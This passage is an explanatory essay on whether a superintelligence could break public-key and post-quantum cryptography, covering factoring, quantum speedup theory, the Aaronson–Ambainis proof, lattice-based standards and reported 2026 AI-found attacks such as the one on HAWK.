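Nobody has proved that factoring is hard for classical computers. Richard Jozsa told Freiberger in 2015 that it was "not at all out of the question" for a number theorist to find a fast method within a week. In *Polynomial Time Factoring Algorithm*, the programmer George Hotz, writing as geohot (2026), predicted that AI would soon find one. His best argument is that factoring has a lot of structure and existing methods exploit some of it, so an AI may only need to exploit a little more. He also notes that nobody proved that primality testing is in P until 2002.

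The evidence against a polynomial-time classical factoring algorithm is still that people have long tried and failed to find one. That evidence is weaker now that AI systems have refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which had also survived years of scrutiny. But a polynomial-time factoring algorithm could be as impractical as the new 3-SAT algorithms, and a classical algorithm could break real keys without running in polynomial time.

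Hotz goes further and suggests that P = BQP, meaning that classical computers could match quantum ones on every yes-or-no problem. A fast classical factoring method would not prove this. It might not break elliptic-curve codes either, since nobody knows how to turn their discrete logarithms into a factoring problem. A superintelligence that had solved only factoring could still want a quantum computer for other problems.

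A superintelligence could also attack the way people use a code rather than its mathematics. For example, stealing a private key from a badly protected server needs no new algorithm. Newsroom America reports that AI agents working under human supervision at Google DeepMind found two weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA systems.

### The disclosures of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that AI companies had told the government of discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*). The agency urged the owners of classified and military networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, the replacement codes designed to resist quantum attack. US agencies saw no immediate, widespread threat, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *NSA, CISA and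 ONCD say AI firms disclosed crypto findings* (2026).

Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) gave more detail. The companies said that:

- their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models;
- the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed;
- they don't affect the US post-quantum standards, and have nothing to do with Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography;
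- they are not an immediate threat to the public.

Both companies are moving their own systems to post-quantum codes several years earlier than planned, in the first half of 2027. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

They have not said which systems are affected, whether the weaknesses concern factoring or discrete logarithms, how much easier the weaknesses make an attack, or whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. The advice to switch codes does not show which of the two problems is involved, because the post-quantum standards replace both RSA and elliptic-curve systems. Tangermann's headline, that the labs have "broken major encryption protocols", goes further than anything the NSA or the companies have stated.

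The disclosures are still good evidence that AI can help find mathematical weaknesses that cryptographers have missed. They make it more plausible that a superintelligence could break some codes without quantum hardware, but they don't establish it.

### What breaking these codes would give

An attacker who could break public-key codes could read private messages, including old ones. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later. The attacker could also forge digital signatures, which prove where a message or program came from. With a software company's signing key, they could pass off malicious code as an official update.

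Cryptocurrencies are especially exposed, because a forged signature can move money and no bank can reverse the payment. Babbush and colleagues count more than 1.7 million bitcoins under an old type of locking script that permanently displays the public key. Most newer addresses hide the key until the owner spends the money. A thief would then have about ten minutes on average to forge a signature before the network records the payment. A fast superconducting quantum computer might just manage that, but a neutral-atom one could not.

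A quantum computer would have to break most keys one at a time. In a year, one machine could break about 29,000 elliptic-curve keys at 18 minutes each, or about 70 RSA keys at five days each. Many web connections create a new key for every session, so reading a large archive of their recorded traffic would take a separate run for each session. The machine's owner would gain most from breaking keys that protect many things at once. In a few cryptocurrency systems, a single quantum calculation would produce a permanent backdoor that an ordinary computer could use.

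Much encryption would survive quantum computers. Once two computers share a secret key, they usually switch to a cipher such as AES, which has no known pattern for Shor's algorithm to exploit. Grover's algorithm would need about $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ rounds to find a 128-bit AES key. That would take about 460,000 years even at a million rounds a second, which is far faster than any planned machine could run. But the cipher's strength doesn't help if an attacker can break the exchange that set up the shared key. Grover's algorithm would also be too slow to threaten Bitcoin mining.

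Code-breaking would give a superintelligence information, money and control over other people's computers. These powers could be dangerous, but they would not make it better at reasoning, and they would shrink as users moved to codes that Shor's algorithm can't break.

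## Which kinds of structure allow very large speedups

Shor's algorithm works because the remainders in its calculation repeat at regular intervals. Superpolynomial speedups grow faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, and nobody has a complete list of the other patterns that would let a superintelligence with a quantum computer achieve them. Apart from simulating quantum physics, most of the known examples come with a promise, which is a guarantee that the input belongs to a small, special set. The quantum algorithm relies on this promise to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel.

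### Simon's problem

Daniel Simon found one of the simplest examples. It gave Shor the crucial idea for factoring, as Aaronson (2022) recounts in *How Much Structure Is Needed for Huge Quantum Speedups?*

A black box turns each string of $n$ bits into another string of $n$ bits. It hides a secret string $s$, which is not all zeros. Two different inputs give the same output exactly when they differ in the positions where $s$ has a 1, and nowhere else. The task is to find $s$. With three bits and $s = 110$, flipping the first two bits of any input leaves the output unchanged:

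| Inputs | Output |
|---|---|
| 000 and 110 | 101 |
| 001 and 111 | 010 |
| 010 and 100 | 000 |
| 011 and 101 | 110 |

A classical computer identifies $s$ by finding two inputs with the same output. Until then, each pair of inputs it has tried rules out only one candidate for $s$. After $q$ queries it has tried $q(q-1)/2$ pairs, and there are $2^n - 1$ candidates, so it needs about $2^{n/2}$ queries.

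A quantum computer proceeds as follows:

1. Hadamard gates create an equal superposition of all eight inputs, and one query writes the outputs into a second set of qubits.
2. The computer measures the output. Suppose it is 000. The first three qubits then hold only 010 and 100, each with amplitude $1/\sqrt{2}$.
3. The computer applies a Hadamard gate to each of these three qubits and measures them.

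In step 3, the outcome $y$ has amplitude

$$\frac{1}{4}\left[(-1)^{010 \cdot y} + (-1)^{100 \cdot y}\right]$$

where the dot counts the positions in which both strings have a 1. If $y$ has a 1 in exactly one of the first two positions, the two terms cancel. The only possible outcomes are 000, 001, 110 and 111, each with probability $1/4$. Any other output in step 2 would lead to the same four, because the two remaining inputs always differ by $s$.

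Every possible outcome shares an even number of 1s with $s$. The outcome 001 therefore shows that the third bit of $s$ is 0, and 110 shows that its first two bits are equal. Since $s$ is not all zeros, it must be 110. In general, $n - 1$ independent outcomes are enough to determine $s$. For $n = 100$, a quantum computer needs about 100 queries and a classical one about $10^{15}$.

The problem has no known use. When Aaronson wrote in 2022, nobody knew of a real program with a hidden pattern of this kind that was hard for a classical computer to find. Factoring is different because ordinary arithmetic supplies the hidden pattern.

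### The hidden subgroup problem

Simon's problem and Shor's are both cases of the hidden subgroup problem. A group is a collection of things that one can combine and undo, such as the integers under addition or the rotations of a wheel. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group. The black box gives two members of the group the same value exactly when they differ by a member of an unknown subgroup, and the task is to find that subgroup.

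| Problem | Group | Hidden subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| Simon's problem | $n$-bit strings, where combining two means flipping bits | the all-zeros string and $s$ |
| Period finding | whole numbers under addition | multiples of the period $r$ |
| Discrete logarithm $r$ | pairs of whole numbers | multiples of $(r, 1)$ |
| Hidden reflection | rotations and reflections of a regular polygon (dihedral group) | one reflection, and doing nothing |
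| Graph isomorphism | all rearrangements of a set of points (symmetric group) | rearrangements that leave a network unchanged |

The groups in the top three rows are commutative, meaning the order in which elements are combined doesn't matter. For such groups, a Fourier transform lets each run give partial information about the subgroup, and a modest number of runs is enough to identify it. Sean Hallgren extended the method to Pell's equation, $x^2 - dy^2 = 1$, whose smallest whole-number solution can be enormous.

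Order does matter in the other two groups. Turning a square by 90 degrees and then reflecting it gives a different result from reflecting it first. In the dihedral case, each run produces a qubit whose amplitudes encode the hidden reflection as an angle, but measuring the qubit reveals at most one bit. Greg Kuperberg found a way to combine many such qubits, but it takes more than polynomial time. The problem matters in practice because it is linked to the lattices used in post-quantum cryptography.

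Graph isomorphism is the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from their labels. Aaronson noted in 2022 that researchers had tried for 27 years to find a fast quantum algorithm for it, without success. In 2006 Hallgren and four colleagues showed that measuring the state from each run separately can't work, and that the computer would have to measure the states from many runs jointly.

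Mark Ettinger, Peter Høyer and Emanuel Knill proved in 1997 that a polynomial number of queries yields enough information to identify the subgroup in any finite group. The obstacle is extracting the answer from that information, which researchers don't know how to do without using exponentially many gates.

### Speedups from other kinds of structure

In 2002 Andrew Childs and colleagues designed a maze called the welded trees, which has no hidden subgroup. Its entrance splits into two paths, each of which splits into two more, and so on for $n$ levels. A mirror image of this tree leads to the exit, and a random cycle joins the branch tips of the two trees. Every junction has a meaningless label, and querying a label returns only the labels of the neighbouring junctions.

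A classical explorer reaches the middle easily, because two of the three paths at each junction lead towards it. Beyond the middle, two of the three paths lead back and nothing marks the right one, so finding the exit takes about $2^{n/2}$ queries.

In a quantum walk, amplitude spreads along all the paths at once. Junctions at the same distance from the entrance have equal amplitudes, so the walk behaves as it would on a line of $2n + 2$ points and reaches the far end in polynomial time. For $n = 100$, this reduces a maze of about $5 \times 10^{30}$ junctions to a line of 202 points.

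Forrelation, the problem behind Raz and Tal's oracle, involves two lists that each look random, and the only structure is in how they are related. A quantum computer can solve one version with a single query, and no other problem it can solve with one query has a larger gap between the number of queries that quantum and classical computers need.

Another example is the Jones polynomial, which helps mathematicians tell knots apart. Dorit Aharonov, Vaughan Jones and Zeph Landau found a fast quantum algorithm that estimates its value at certain points by treating each crossing of the strands as a quantum gate. A programmer can also translate any polynomial-time quantum computation into a question about a knot, so the speedup is a form of quantum simulation.

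In a panel discussion published as *Future of Quantum Computing* (2025), Aaronson said that big speedups are fairly typical for quantum problems, because these problems have the whole structure of quantum mechanics, while purely classical problems have to be much more specialised to allow them. Childs added that quantum algorithms can use more than one kind of structure, and that Fourier transforms may work quite differently from the simulation of physical systems.

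### A search problem with a random black box

*Verifiable Quantum Advantage without Structure* (Yamakawa and Zhandry, 2022) presents a very large speedup that needs no pattern in the black box. The black box is a random oracle, in which the answer to each possible question is in effect chosen by a coin toss and then stays fixed.

Their problem resembles a word puzzle with an enormous alphabet. The oracle marks each letter as good or bad, and the solver has to find a word of $n$ letters, all good, in a fixed dictionary. Without the dictionary this would be easy, since about half the letters are good. The dictionary is an error-correcting code, a set of words that differ so much from each other that a reader can recover one even if some of its letters change.

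A classical solver that checks a polynomial number of letters can spell at most $2^{n^c}$ dictionary words with them, where $c$ is a fixed number below 1. Each word has a $2^{-n}$ chance of containing only good letters. If $c$ were $1/2$ and $n$ were 400, the solver could spell at most about a million words, and the chance that any of them contained only good letters would be at most about $2^{-380}$.

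The quantum algorithm has to prepare a superposition of the dictionary words made up entirely of good letters. It can easily prepare a superposition of all the dictionary words, or of all the strings of good letters, but not of their overlap. A Fourier transform turns the overlap into a superposition in which each term is a word from a related "dual" dictionary plus a pattern of errors. The computer starts with dual words and errors, adds them, uses a decoder to erase its separate records of the two, and then reverses the transform. Measuring the result gives a solution. Decoded quantum interferometry, a newer method for optimisation, uses a similar idea.

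Anyone can check the solution on an ordinary computer. A large fault-tolerant quantum computer could run the algorithm if a standard scrambling function such as SHA-2 replaced the oracle, although the solution has no obvious use. The problem has structure in its dictionary but not in the oracle.

### Why patterns are necessary

Theorists have proved that some problems lack the structure that a very large speedup needs. As described earlier, if a yes-or-no question is defined for every possible input, with no promise, and a quantum algorithm needs $q$ queries to answer it, a classical one needs at most about $q^4$. In 1998, Robert Beals and colleagues proved a weaker limit of about $q^6$ by the following argument.

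Suppose some input has $b$ separate groups of bits, and flipping any one group changes the answer. A quantum algorithm must detect whether a group has flipped, which is at least as hard as a blind search among $b$ items, so the number of queries it needs, $q$, is at least about $\sqrt{b}$. If $b$ is the largest such number for any input, a classical algorithm needs at most about $b^3$ queries, which is at most about $q^6$. For some questions, the speedup is much smaller. To find out whether a list has an odd number of 1s, a quantum computer still needs half as many queries as there are entries.

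A promise doesn't guarantee a large speedup either. In the collision problem, each output of a function comes from exactly two inputs, and the task is to find such a pair. After one query and a measurement of the output, a quantum computer holds a superposition of two matching inputs, but measuring it reveals only one. For a trillion inputs, a classical computer needs about a million queries and a quantum computer about 10,000. Aaronson and Yaoyun Shi proved that a quantum computer can't do substantially better. The promise doesn't help more because it doesn't restrict where the pairs are. In *The Need for Structure in Quantum Speedups* (2009), Aaronson and Ambainis proved that the speedup is also at most polynomial for every problem where shuffling the inputs and relabeling the outputs doesn't change the answer.

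The possible speedup also depends on what each query returns. If each query checks whether two points in a network are directly connected, quantum computers gain at most a polynomial speedup on any question whose answer doesn't depend on how the points are labelled. This limit doesn't apply to the welded trees problem because each query there returns a junction's neighbours. A promise, which restricts the allowed inputs, can also be too strict for a large speedup. *A Framework for Ruling Out Quantum Speedups* (2026) notes that a problem with only polynomially many allowed inputs can't have a superpolynomial speedup, at least in the number of queries.

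### The Aaronson–Ambainis theorem

These results left open what happens under a mild promise, such as one that half of all inputs satisfy. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that even then, a classical computer could match a quantum one on most inputs with only polynomially more queries. They showed that this would follow from a statement about polynomials, now called the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture.

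Let $p$ be a polynomial in $n$ bits that always lies between 0 and 1. Its degree $d$ is the largest number of bits that it multiplies together in one term. The influence of bit $i$ is the squared change in $p$ when that bit flips, averaged over all inputs:

$$\mathrm{Inf}_i(p) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\big(p(x) - p(x^{i})\big)^2\right]$$

where $x^{i}$ is $x$ with bit $i$ flipped. Turturean (2026), in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, showed that any such polynomial that isn't constant has a bit with

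$$\mathrm{Inf}_i(p) \ge \left(\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{d}\right)^7$$

Here $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ is the variance of $p$ over all inputs. The bound doesn't depend on the number of bits.

*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the announcement from Turturean's employer, PSI, gives the degree-2 example $0.1 + 0.5x_4 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 0.1x_3$. Bit 4 has influence 0.25, while the others have 0.02 or less. The theorem guarantees only that at least one bit has influence of about $10^{-10}$ or more, but it would guarantee the same for a polynomial in a trillion bits with the same degree and variance. The limit on degree is essential. In a majority vote among about a million voters, each has an influence of only about 0.0008, which is possible because the polynomial for majority has a very high degree.

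The link to quantum computers is that after $T$ queries, the probability of a "yes" is a polynomial in the input bits, of degree at most $2T$. Each query can raise the degree of the amplitudes by at most one, and squaring them doubles it. A classical computer can therefore imitate the quantum algorithm like this:

1. Calculate which bit has the most influence on the polynomial, which takes no queries.
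2. Query that bit and substitute its value.
3. Repeat until the polynomial is nearly constant, then report its average value.

The process ends because the influences of all the bits add up to at most $2T$ at the start, and each query reduces the expected total by the influence of the bit it reads. Turturean calculated that $(4T)^8 \varepsilon^{-14} \delta^{-8}$ queries are enough to estimate the probability of a "yes" to within $\varepsilon$ on all but a fraction $\delta$ of inputs. For $T = 10$ and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, that is about $7 \times 10^{34}$, so the theorem limits quantum speedups but doesn't provide a practical method. *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder, 2026) gives a much better bound for problems with a promise. If a fraction $\delta$ of all inputs satisfies the promise, a number of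 queries proportional to $T^6/(\varepsilon\delta)^2$ gives the right answer on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them.

A superpolynomial saving on typical allowed inputs therefore requires a promise that very few inputs satisfy. Of the 16.8 million functions from three-bit strings to three-bit strings, 11,760 (0.07%) satisfy Simon's promise. For ten-bit strings, the share is about one in $10^{1600}$.

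The theorem covers most inputs but can't cover all of them. Suppose the task is to distinguish functions with Simon's pattern from functions that are far from having it. Nearly every function belongs to one of these two groups, and a quantum computer needs exponentially fewer queries than a classical one to be reliable on every function in both groups. But a classical program that always answers "no pattern" is right for almost all of these functions.

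A research system run by PSI and built on a non-public Anthropic model produced a complete proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the third day, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. According to *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), the central idea concerns certificates. A certificate is a set of bits that is enough to fix the answer for a given input. A certificate for "yes" and one for "no" must disagree on some bit, or a single input could contain both. If all the certificates are small, some bits must therefore appear in many of them. The new step was to prove, using a weighted version of certificates, that some bit must then have a large influence. Huffstutler and colleagues, who had spent four months on a similar approach with ChatGPT, lacked this step.

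In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) writes that the proof rules out only a type of speedup that he and most of his colleagues already doubted. He was replying to some readers who took it to mean that quantum computers would never beat classical ones. The proof doesn't affect Shor's algorithm, whose inputs are periodic, or the simulation of chemistry, which generally doesn't use a black box. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (Swayne, 2026) explains that the proof limits only how often a computer must read its input and places no general limit on computing time.

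### Why the word puzzle does not contradict the theorem

Yamakawa and Zhandry's puzzle has an exponential speedup with a random oracle. The theorem doesn't forbid this, because it applies to yes-or-no questions and their puzzle is a search with a huge number of solutions.

If the puzzle had only one solution, a solver could break it into questions such as "Is the first bit of the solution a 1?" By the theorem, a classical computer could answer these for most oracles and so find the solution one bit at a time. When there are many solutions, the quantum algorithm returns a different one on each run. A classical computer can estimate how often the first bit is a 1, but that doesn't produce a solution. Fixing the bits one at a time also fails, because the chance that a solution begins with a given string soon becomes too small to estimate.

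Yamakawa and Zhandry had already shown that if the conjecture were true, this randomness would be unavoidable, and a quantum computer could use solutions to prove to a sceptic that it had generated new random bits. Turturean has since proved the conjecture, so these results no longer depend on assuming it.

### Whether the short list reflects nature or limited search

Large speedups may be rare by nature, because a problem must meet two demanding conditions to have one. It needs a pattern that makes wrong answers cancel, and that pattern must not also give a classical computer a fast method. Aaronson calls this the "law of conservation of weirdness", meaning that every problem with an exponential quantum speedup seems to have some odd feature for the algorithm to exploit. He wrote in 2022 that researchers need more problems worth solving as much as they need new techniques, because much of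 what remains after ruling out NP-complete problems is esoteric. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026) reports that researchers find more tasks with a possible quantum advantage every year, but that the stronger speedups are considerably rarer. *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) says researchers don't know whether most known superpolynomial advantages hold for typical inputs.

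The other answer is that people have not looked hard enough. *The Grand Challenge of Quantum Applications* (2025) describes work on the hidden subgroup problem and similar algebraic questions as a "sparsely populated subfield", and suggests that academic and corporate incentives discourage risky research on new algorithms. Yamakawa and Zhandry's speedup appeared 28 years after Shor's, so other kinds may still be undiscovered.

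People have also missed better algorithms for problems they studied much more intensively. The fast Fourier transform, a standard tool in signal processing, had needed about $N \log N$ operations since the 1960s. Aaronson reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's AI cut the number to roughly $N\sqrt{\log N}$ and proved that no method of the same type can do much better. The improvement is small and the algorithm is classical, so this is only indirect evidence about quantum speedups.

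Theorems show that very large speedups are impossible for most inputs, but this is weaker evidence about useful problems than it seems, because their inputs are not random. Multiplication, molecules and networks all have structure, and no theorem establishes how much of it a quantum computer could use. *Computer Science Challenges in Quantum Computing* (2026) calls for more research on "white box" models, in which algorithms can examine how their input works instead of only querying it. Large speedups are probably rare among all possible problems, but nobody has good evidence about how rare they are among useful ones.

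A superintelligence could look for new speedups where no theorem rules them out. The hidden subgroup problem for non-commutative groups is an obvious place to start, because a few queries provide enough information to solve it and only an efficient way to process that information is missing. A superintelligence could also search practical problems for patterns that people have overlooked. The AI agents tested in *QuantumMind* (Zuo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) do a limited version of this by matching problems to a list of known quantum methods, but they don't try to invent new ones.

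Confirming a quantum speedup requires both a fast quantum algorithm and evidence that no classical algorithm does nearly as well. A superintelligence could therefore discover new speedups, but it could also eliminate some existing ones by finding classical algorithms that do nearly as well.

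## Whether post-quantum cryptography would hold

Governments and companies are replacing RSA and elliptic-curve systems with post-quantum algorithms, which run on classical computers. NIST (2024), the US standards agency, released the first three standards. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA produce digital signatures. ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA relies on hash functions, which scramble data into short fingerprints.

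Shor's algorithm doesn't break any of these post-quantum schemes, so a superintelligence with a quantum computer would need new methods to break them. In November 2026, an AI model found a new method for attacking the type of lattice behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It is far too slow to use, and cryptographers disagree about how much it should worry them.

### Learning with errors

Most lattice codes depend on a problem called learning with errors (LWE), which asks for the solution to a set of slightly wrong equations. Ngo, in *A quasi-poly. time quantum algorithm for EDCP over power-of-two moduli*, gives a small example with two secret numbers, in which only remainders on division by 11 count:

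$$5s_1 + 2s_2 = 5, \qquad s_1 - 3s_2 = 4, \qquad 4s_1 + 7s_2 = 7$$

School algebra gives $s_1 = 2$ and $s_2 = 3$. The first equation, for instance, becomes $10 + 6 = 16$, which leaves a remainder of 5.

Now suppose someone adds a small secret error to each right-hand side, so that the three numbers become 6, 4 and 6. Solving the first two equations as if they were exact gives 8 and 5, which is far from the true answer. Algebra fails because multiplying the equations by various numbers magnifies the errors. Five different pairs fit all three equations with errors of at most 1, and an attacker would need more equations to tell which is right. With two unknowns, a computer could try all 121 pairs, but the middle version of ML-KEM has 768 unknowns and takes remainders on division by 3,329.

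The faulty equations can serve as a toy public key, with the pair (2, 3) as the private key. To encrypt one bit, the sender adds some of the equations together. The first two add up to $6s_1 - s_2 = 10$. The sender transmits this sum unchanged for a 0. For a 1, they first add 5 (about half of 11) to the right-hand side, giving 15, or 4 after subtracting 11. The owner of the private key calculates $6 \times 2 - 3 = 9$ and subtracts it from the right-hand side of the equation they receive. The bit was 0 if the result is 1, which is close to 0, and 1 if the result is $-5$, which is equivalent to 6 and close to half of 11.

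The exact right-hand sides for all possible secrets form a grid of points, called a lattice. The errors move the published point slightly off the grid, and an attacker has to find the nearest grid point. This is easy in two or three dimensions, but the best general methods take time that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Oded Regev, who introduced LWE in 2005, proved that anyone who could solve typical cases of LWE could also use a quantum computer to solve the hardest cases of certain lattice problems. Smart points out in *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE* that the theorem requires larger errors than the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards use, so confidence in the standards' actual settings comes from the failure of known attacks.

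### How ML-KEM and ML-DSA add structure

Ordinary LWE needs large keys. To shrink them, ML-KEM replaces each number in the equations with a polynomial with 256 coefficients, and treats $x^{256}$ as $-1$. Multiplying by $x$ then moves every coefficient along one place, and the last one returns to the front with its sign reversed. With four coefficients instead of 256, (5, 1, 2, 7) would become (−7, 5, 1, 2).

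Each polynomial therefore stands for a block of $256 \times 256$ ordinary numbers in which every column is a shifted copy of the first. In the middle version of ML-KEM, nine polynomials with 2,304 coefficients in total represent 589,824 numbers. Its public key is 1,184 bytes, compared with 15,632 bytes for FrodoKEM, a comparable scheme without this structure.

Two quantities describe these structured lattices, and both matter for the new attack. The degree, $n$, is the number of coefficients in each polynomial. The rank, $k$, is roughly the number of secret polynomials, which is 2, 3 or 4 in the three versions of ML-KEM. Cryptographers call the problem Module-LWE, or Ring-LWE when the rank is 1.

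ML-DSA has the same degree but higher ranks and a much larger modulus. The signer commits to some random polynomials and hashes the commitment with the message to get an unpredictable challenge. The signer then multiplies the secret polynomials by the challenge and combines the result with the random ones to produce the signature. Anyone can check the signature against the public key, but forging one means solving a lattice problem.

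### Hash functions, AES and quantum search

SLH-DSA builds its signatures from hash functions rather than lattices. In the simplest version of the idea, a user signs a single bit by picking two random numbers, publishing the hash of each, and later revealing the first number to sign a 0 or the second to sign a 1. To forge the opposite bit, an attacker would have to find an input that produces the other hash. SLH-DSA extends this with large trees of hashes, so that one 32-byte public key can verify signatures on an enormous number of messages.

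The main drawback of hash-based signatures is their size. The smallest SLH-DSA signature takes 7,856 bytes, compared with 2,420 for ML-DSA. Hash functions also can't replace ML-KEM, because nobody knows how to build practical public-key encryption from them alone.

Like the AES cipher, a good hash function has no known pattern for a quantum computer to exploit, so an attacker is left with Grover's square-root search. The last column below again assumes a million rounds a second.

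| Target | Classical steps | Quantum steps | Time on one quantum computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 key | $2^{128}$ | about $2^{64}$ | 460,000 years |
| AES-256 key | $2^{256}$ | about $2^{128}$ | $8 \times 10^{24}$ years |
| An input with a given SHA-256 hash | $2^{256}$ | about $2^{128}$ | $8 \times 10^{24}$ years |
| Two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash | $2^{128}$ | about $2^{85}$ | $10^{12}$ years |

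The last attack would also need a quantum memory with about $2^{85}$ entries. Extra machines again help little, and finding one AES-128 key in a year would take about 210 billion of these quantum computers. Anyone still worried can double the key length, which squares the attacker's work while adding little work for the user.

A superintelligence might instead find a flaw inside AES. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the AI model Claude Mythos Preview sped up the best attack on a weakened version of AES-128, with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling, by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack still needs the victim to encrypt $2^{105}$ messages of the attacker's choice, so even the weakened cipher is safe in practice. The same model broke 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, in under an hour on a desktop computer. The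 best earlier attack on 13 rounds took $2^{86}$ steps.

### Quantum attacks on lattices before November 2026

In 2002 Regev connected lattices to the dihedral coset problem, which comes from the hidden subgroup problem for reflections. In this problem, a quantum computer receives many samples, each a superposition of the pairs $(0, x)$ and $(1, x + s)$, with addition modulo a large number $N$. The number $x$ is random for each sample, while $s$ is a fixed secret that the computer must find. An algorithm that found $s$ quickly, even with some faulty samples, would break LWE.

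Greg Kuperberg's algorithm for the dihedral coset problem is faster than exponential, but it doesn't help with lattices. Bai, Jangir and colleagues (2025), in *A quasi-polynomial time quantum algorithm for the extrapolated dihedral coset problem*, explain that translating LWE with $n$ unknowns produces an $N$ of about $2^{n^2}$ and a limited supply of samples. Kuperberg's method then takes roughly $2^{n^2/\log n}$ steps, more than the roughly $2^n$ that classical attacks take. Their own algorithm is much faster on a related problem, but it needs more samples than the translation supplies. It also works only when the modulus is a power of two, which rules out ML-KEM's modulus of 3,329.

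*Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (Chen, 2024) announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for LWE with certain ratios of modulus to error. The modulus had to be very large compared with the errors and the number of equations. Within days, Smart checked these conditions against real systems. The attack would not have reached ML-KEM, because that would have required a modulus of at least tens of millions, but it would have applied to BGV, a scheme for computing on encrypted data.

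Eight days after the paper appeared, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found a mistake in the algorithm's ninth step. Chen could not repair it and withdrew the claim.

Daniel Simon, whose 1994 problem inspired Shor's algorithm, made a stronger claim in *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026). He started from Regev's method of combining many samples by adding up random subsets of known numbers. The computer must then erase its record of which subset it used, or the amplitudes will not interfere. Regev's way of erasing it requires working out the subset from its total, which is a hard problem. Simon claimed to avoid this step.

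If he were right, quantum computers could also break schemes based on lattices without extra structure. Cryptographers evidently did not accept the proof, because at the end of November they still considered those schemes secure against quantum attack.

### The attack on HAWK

The first AI success against a serious post-quantum candidate did not need a quantum computer. The candidate was HAWK, a signature scheme under review for a later round of standards. The Hacker News (2026) reports that HAWK was the only lattice scheme among the nine candidates left in May 2026.

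HAWK's private key is, in effect, the way to turn a disguised lattice back into a simple one. Earlier work had shown that attackers could exploit a certain kind of symmetry, a way of moving the lattice so that it lands on itself. Nobody knew whether HAWK's lattice had a symmetry that an attacker could find. Claude Mythos Preview found one, and Anthropic published the attack in July 2026.

For HAWK-256, a small version published as a challenge, the attack reduced the expected work from $2^{64}$ steps to $2^{38}$. At a billion steps a second, that cuts the time from 585 years to less than five minutes. The attack still takes exponential time, and the full-size versions, HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024, remained infeasible to break. But users would have had to double the key size to restore the intended security, and small keys were among HAWK's main attractions. Its designers withdrew it the same month,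 according to *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026).

HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The AI needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, and the researcher supervising it was not a lattice specialist. But reviewers often break candidates before anyone relies on them. In 2022, two human cryptographers broke another candidate, SIKE, with about an hour of computing on an ordinary machine.

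### Anthropic's quantum algorithm for structured lattices

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by an unreleased Claude model, for structured lattices of the kind ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. A panel of cryptographers who saw the work in advance gives its running time in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). (CIRG is the Cryptography Incident Review Group.) Leaving out smaller factors, it is

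$$n^{\,\mathrm{poly}(k)\,\log n}$$

where $n$ is the degree, $k$ is the rank and $\mathrm{poly}(k)$ is some polynomial in the rank. If the rank stays fixed, the time is quasi-polynomial in the degree. It grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. The table shows the difference for the simplest functions of each type:

| Degree $n$ | Quasi-polynomial, $n^{\log_2 n}$ | Exponential, $2^n$ |
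|---|---|---|
| 256 | $2^{64}$ | $2^{256}$ |
| 1,024 | $2^{100}$ | $2^{1024}$ |
| 65,536 | $2^{256}$ | $2^{65536}$ |

The first row of the table makes the attack look practical, but it omits the rank and the constants, which are both in the exponent. CIRG estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations, so the missing factors must multiply the exponent of 64 by more than 15. Existing attacks on the smallest version of ML-KEM take roughly as long as trying every AES-128 key, about $2^{128}$ steps.

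A rough calculation suggests that the new attack, in its present form, would be faster than existing ones only at degrees where both are too slow to use. Suppose it took only $2^{1000}$ steps at degree 256 and the number of steps grew as the formula predicts, while existing attacks took $2^{128}$ steps at that degree and kept growing exponentially. The new attack would become faster at a degree of about 4,600, where both would take around $2^{2300}$ steps.

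A scheme's exposure to the new attack also depends on how designers strengthen it. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the degree at 256 and raise the rank, which steeply increases the attack's cost. FN-DSA, another NIST signature scheme, keeps the rank at 2 and doubles the degree from 512 to 1,024 in its stronger version. The attack's cost grows slowly with degree, so a better version of the algorithm could threaten FN-DSA's safety margin sooner. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, says that the present result does not break FN-DSA either, but that cryptographers should reassess the strength of all three schemes.

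Anthropic's model found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better classical attack on mainstream codes based on either structured or unstructured lattices. The companion papers strengthen the theoretical case for codes based on unstructured lattices, and CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence that those codes can resist quantum computers.

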